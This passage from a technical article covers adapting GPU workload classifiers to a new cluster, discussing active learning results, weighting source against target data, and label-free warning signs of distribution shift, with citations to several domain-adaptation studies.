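| Huawei | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Twitter | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.94 |
| Yahoo, artificial | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Yahoo, real | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.95 |

The results in the last column used 80% of each target collection, far more than 1,280 labels. Progress was much slower than in *ALBADross*, probably because the forest started with no target labels and each new label covered one moment rather than a whole run. The Twitter data, which count tweets, had the least in common with the other collections and improved the least.

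Kelleher and colleagues also found a flaw in an earlier study that had reported faster gains. That study chose points to label from its own test set, so each round removed the hardest points and made the test easier. Kelleher and colleagues kept the pool of points to label separate from the test set. An operator should do the same and measure accuracy on randomly chosen jobs, because jobs chosen for being difficult don't represent the cluster.

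Active learning also works poorly when the initial classifier is bad. *LogAction* (2025), a study of faults in system logs, calls this the cold start problem and cites an earlier method that needed 205 labels on one dataset. A more serious problem is that a classifier can be confidently wrong. H100 inference at 350 watts is so far above the V100 cutoff of 188 watts that the classifier labels it "training" and active learning might never select those windows. Labeling some randomly chosen jobs as well would expose the error.

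### Pooling systems or starting over

With hundreds of labeled jobs from the new system, the remaining question is whether the old examples still help. Ben-David and colleagues analyze classifiers trained to minimize a weighted combination of the two errors:

*α* × target error + (1 − *α*) × source error

Merging the datasets without reweighting them sets *α* to the target's share of the examples. With 600 target windows and 26,400 source windows, *α* is about 2%, so the classifier mostly learns the source system. Setting *α* to 1 ignores the source data. Ben-David and colleagues show that the best value depends on the distance between the systems, the amount of data from each and the complexity of the classifier. A designer can also try several values and compare them on target jobs kept out of training.

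Pooling labeled data from the old and new systems works when one classifier can learn both, as InferNet's did with profiles from two frameworks. It fails when the same readings need different labels on different GPU models, unless the features identify the model or correct for its effect on the readings.

More source data can help if the systems aren't too different. In *Forecasting Workload in Cloud Computing*, Rossi, Visentin and colleagues (2023) predicted processor and memory demand in Google and Alibaba clusters. Their models transferred acceptably between clusters of the same provider but poorly between providers, and a larger source dataset reduced the loss in performance. These models forecast demand and don't classify workloads, so the results are only indirect evidence about classifiers.

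Old data can also do harm when target labels are plentiful. Kelleher and colleagues write that transfer combined with active learning can outperform training on the target alone, but in their published scores, training on the target alone did better for all five collections compared. On the AWS data, the combination reached at most 0.86, against 0.94 for target data alone. When they added every available target label, its score fell to 0.64. The forest trained only on the target had about the same target data, so the old examples probably hurt, although the sudden drop is hard to explain.

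### Warning signs that need no labels

An operator who can't label new jobs can still check whether the telemetry has changed. One test uses the second classifier from weighting, which is trained to distinguish source from target windows. Ben-David and colleagues convert its error rate *e* into a distance, 2(1 − 2*e*), which is 0 if the classifier does no better than guessing and 2 if it is always right. As in the earlier tests, each job's windows should stay on one side of the train-test split. Measuring the same distance between two weeks on the old cluster would show how much is normal.

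The distance doesn't show whether the workload classifier is making errors. It can be large because V100s and H100s differ clearly in free memory, but that difference wouldn't affect a workload classifier that ignores free memory. The labels can also be wrong when the distance is small, because the same readings may now come from different jobs.

The other sign is falling confidence, measured as the average probability of the most likely class. If it drops from 0.95 on the old cluster to 0.75 on the new one, every label could still be correct, with fewer trees voting for each. Confidence can also stay high while accuracy collapses, as in the example of H100 inference at 350 watts. A tree returns the same output for any reading beyond its last cutoff, so its output doesn't become less certain as readings move outside the range of the training data.

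*A Comprehensive Benchmark of Source-Free Universal Domain Adaptation on Time Series Representations* (Mussard, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) tested whether low confidence reveals classes that exist only on the target system. The methods it compared label an example "unknown" if confidence is below a threshold. On images, one method worked well over a wide range of thresholds. On activity data, the same method's score rose gradually as the threshold went from 0.3 to 0.9, then dropped abruptly to zero. The best threshold also varied between source-target pairs, so a threshold that works for a move from V100s to A100s might not work for a move to H100s.

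Mussard and colleagues usually got better results by setting the threshold automatically from the target's own confidence values. Even then, no method that adapted without the source data scored above 65 out of 100 on a measure that combines accuracy on known and unknown classes. Their data came from body sensors and brain electrodes, so these scores may not carry over to GPU telemetry. If either warning sign appears, an operator can measure the errors by labeling a random sample of jobs or by running the positive controls described earlier.
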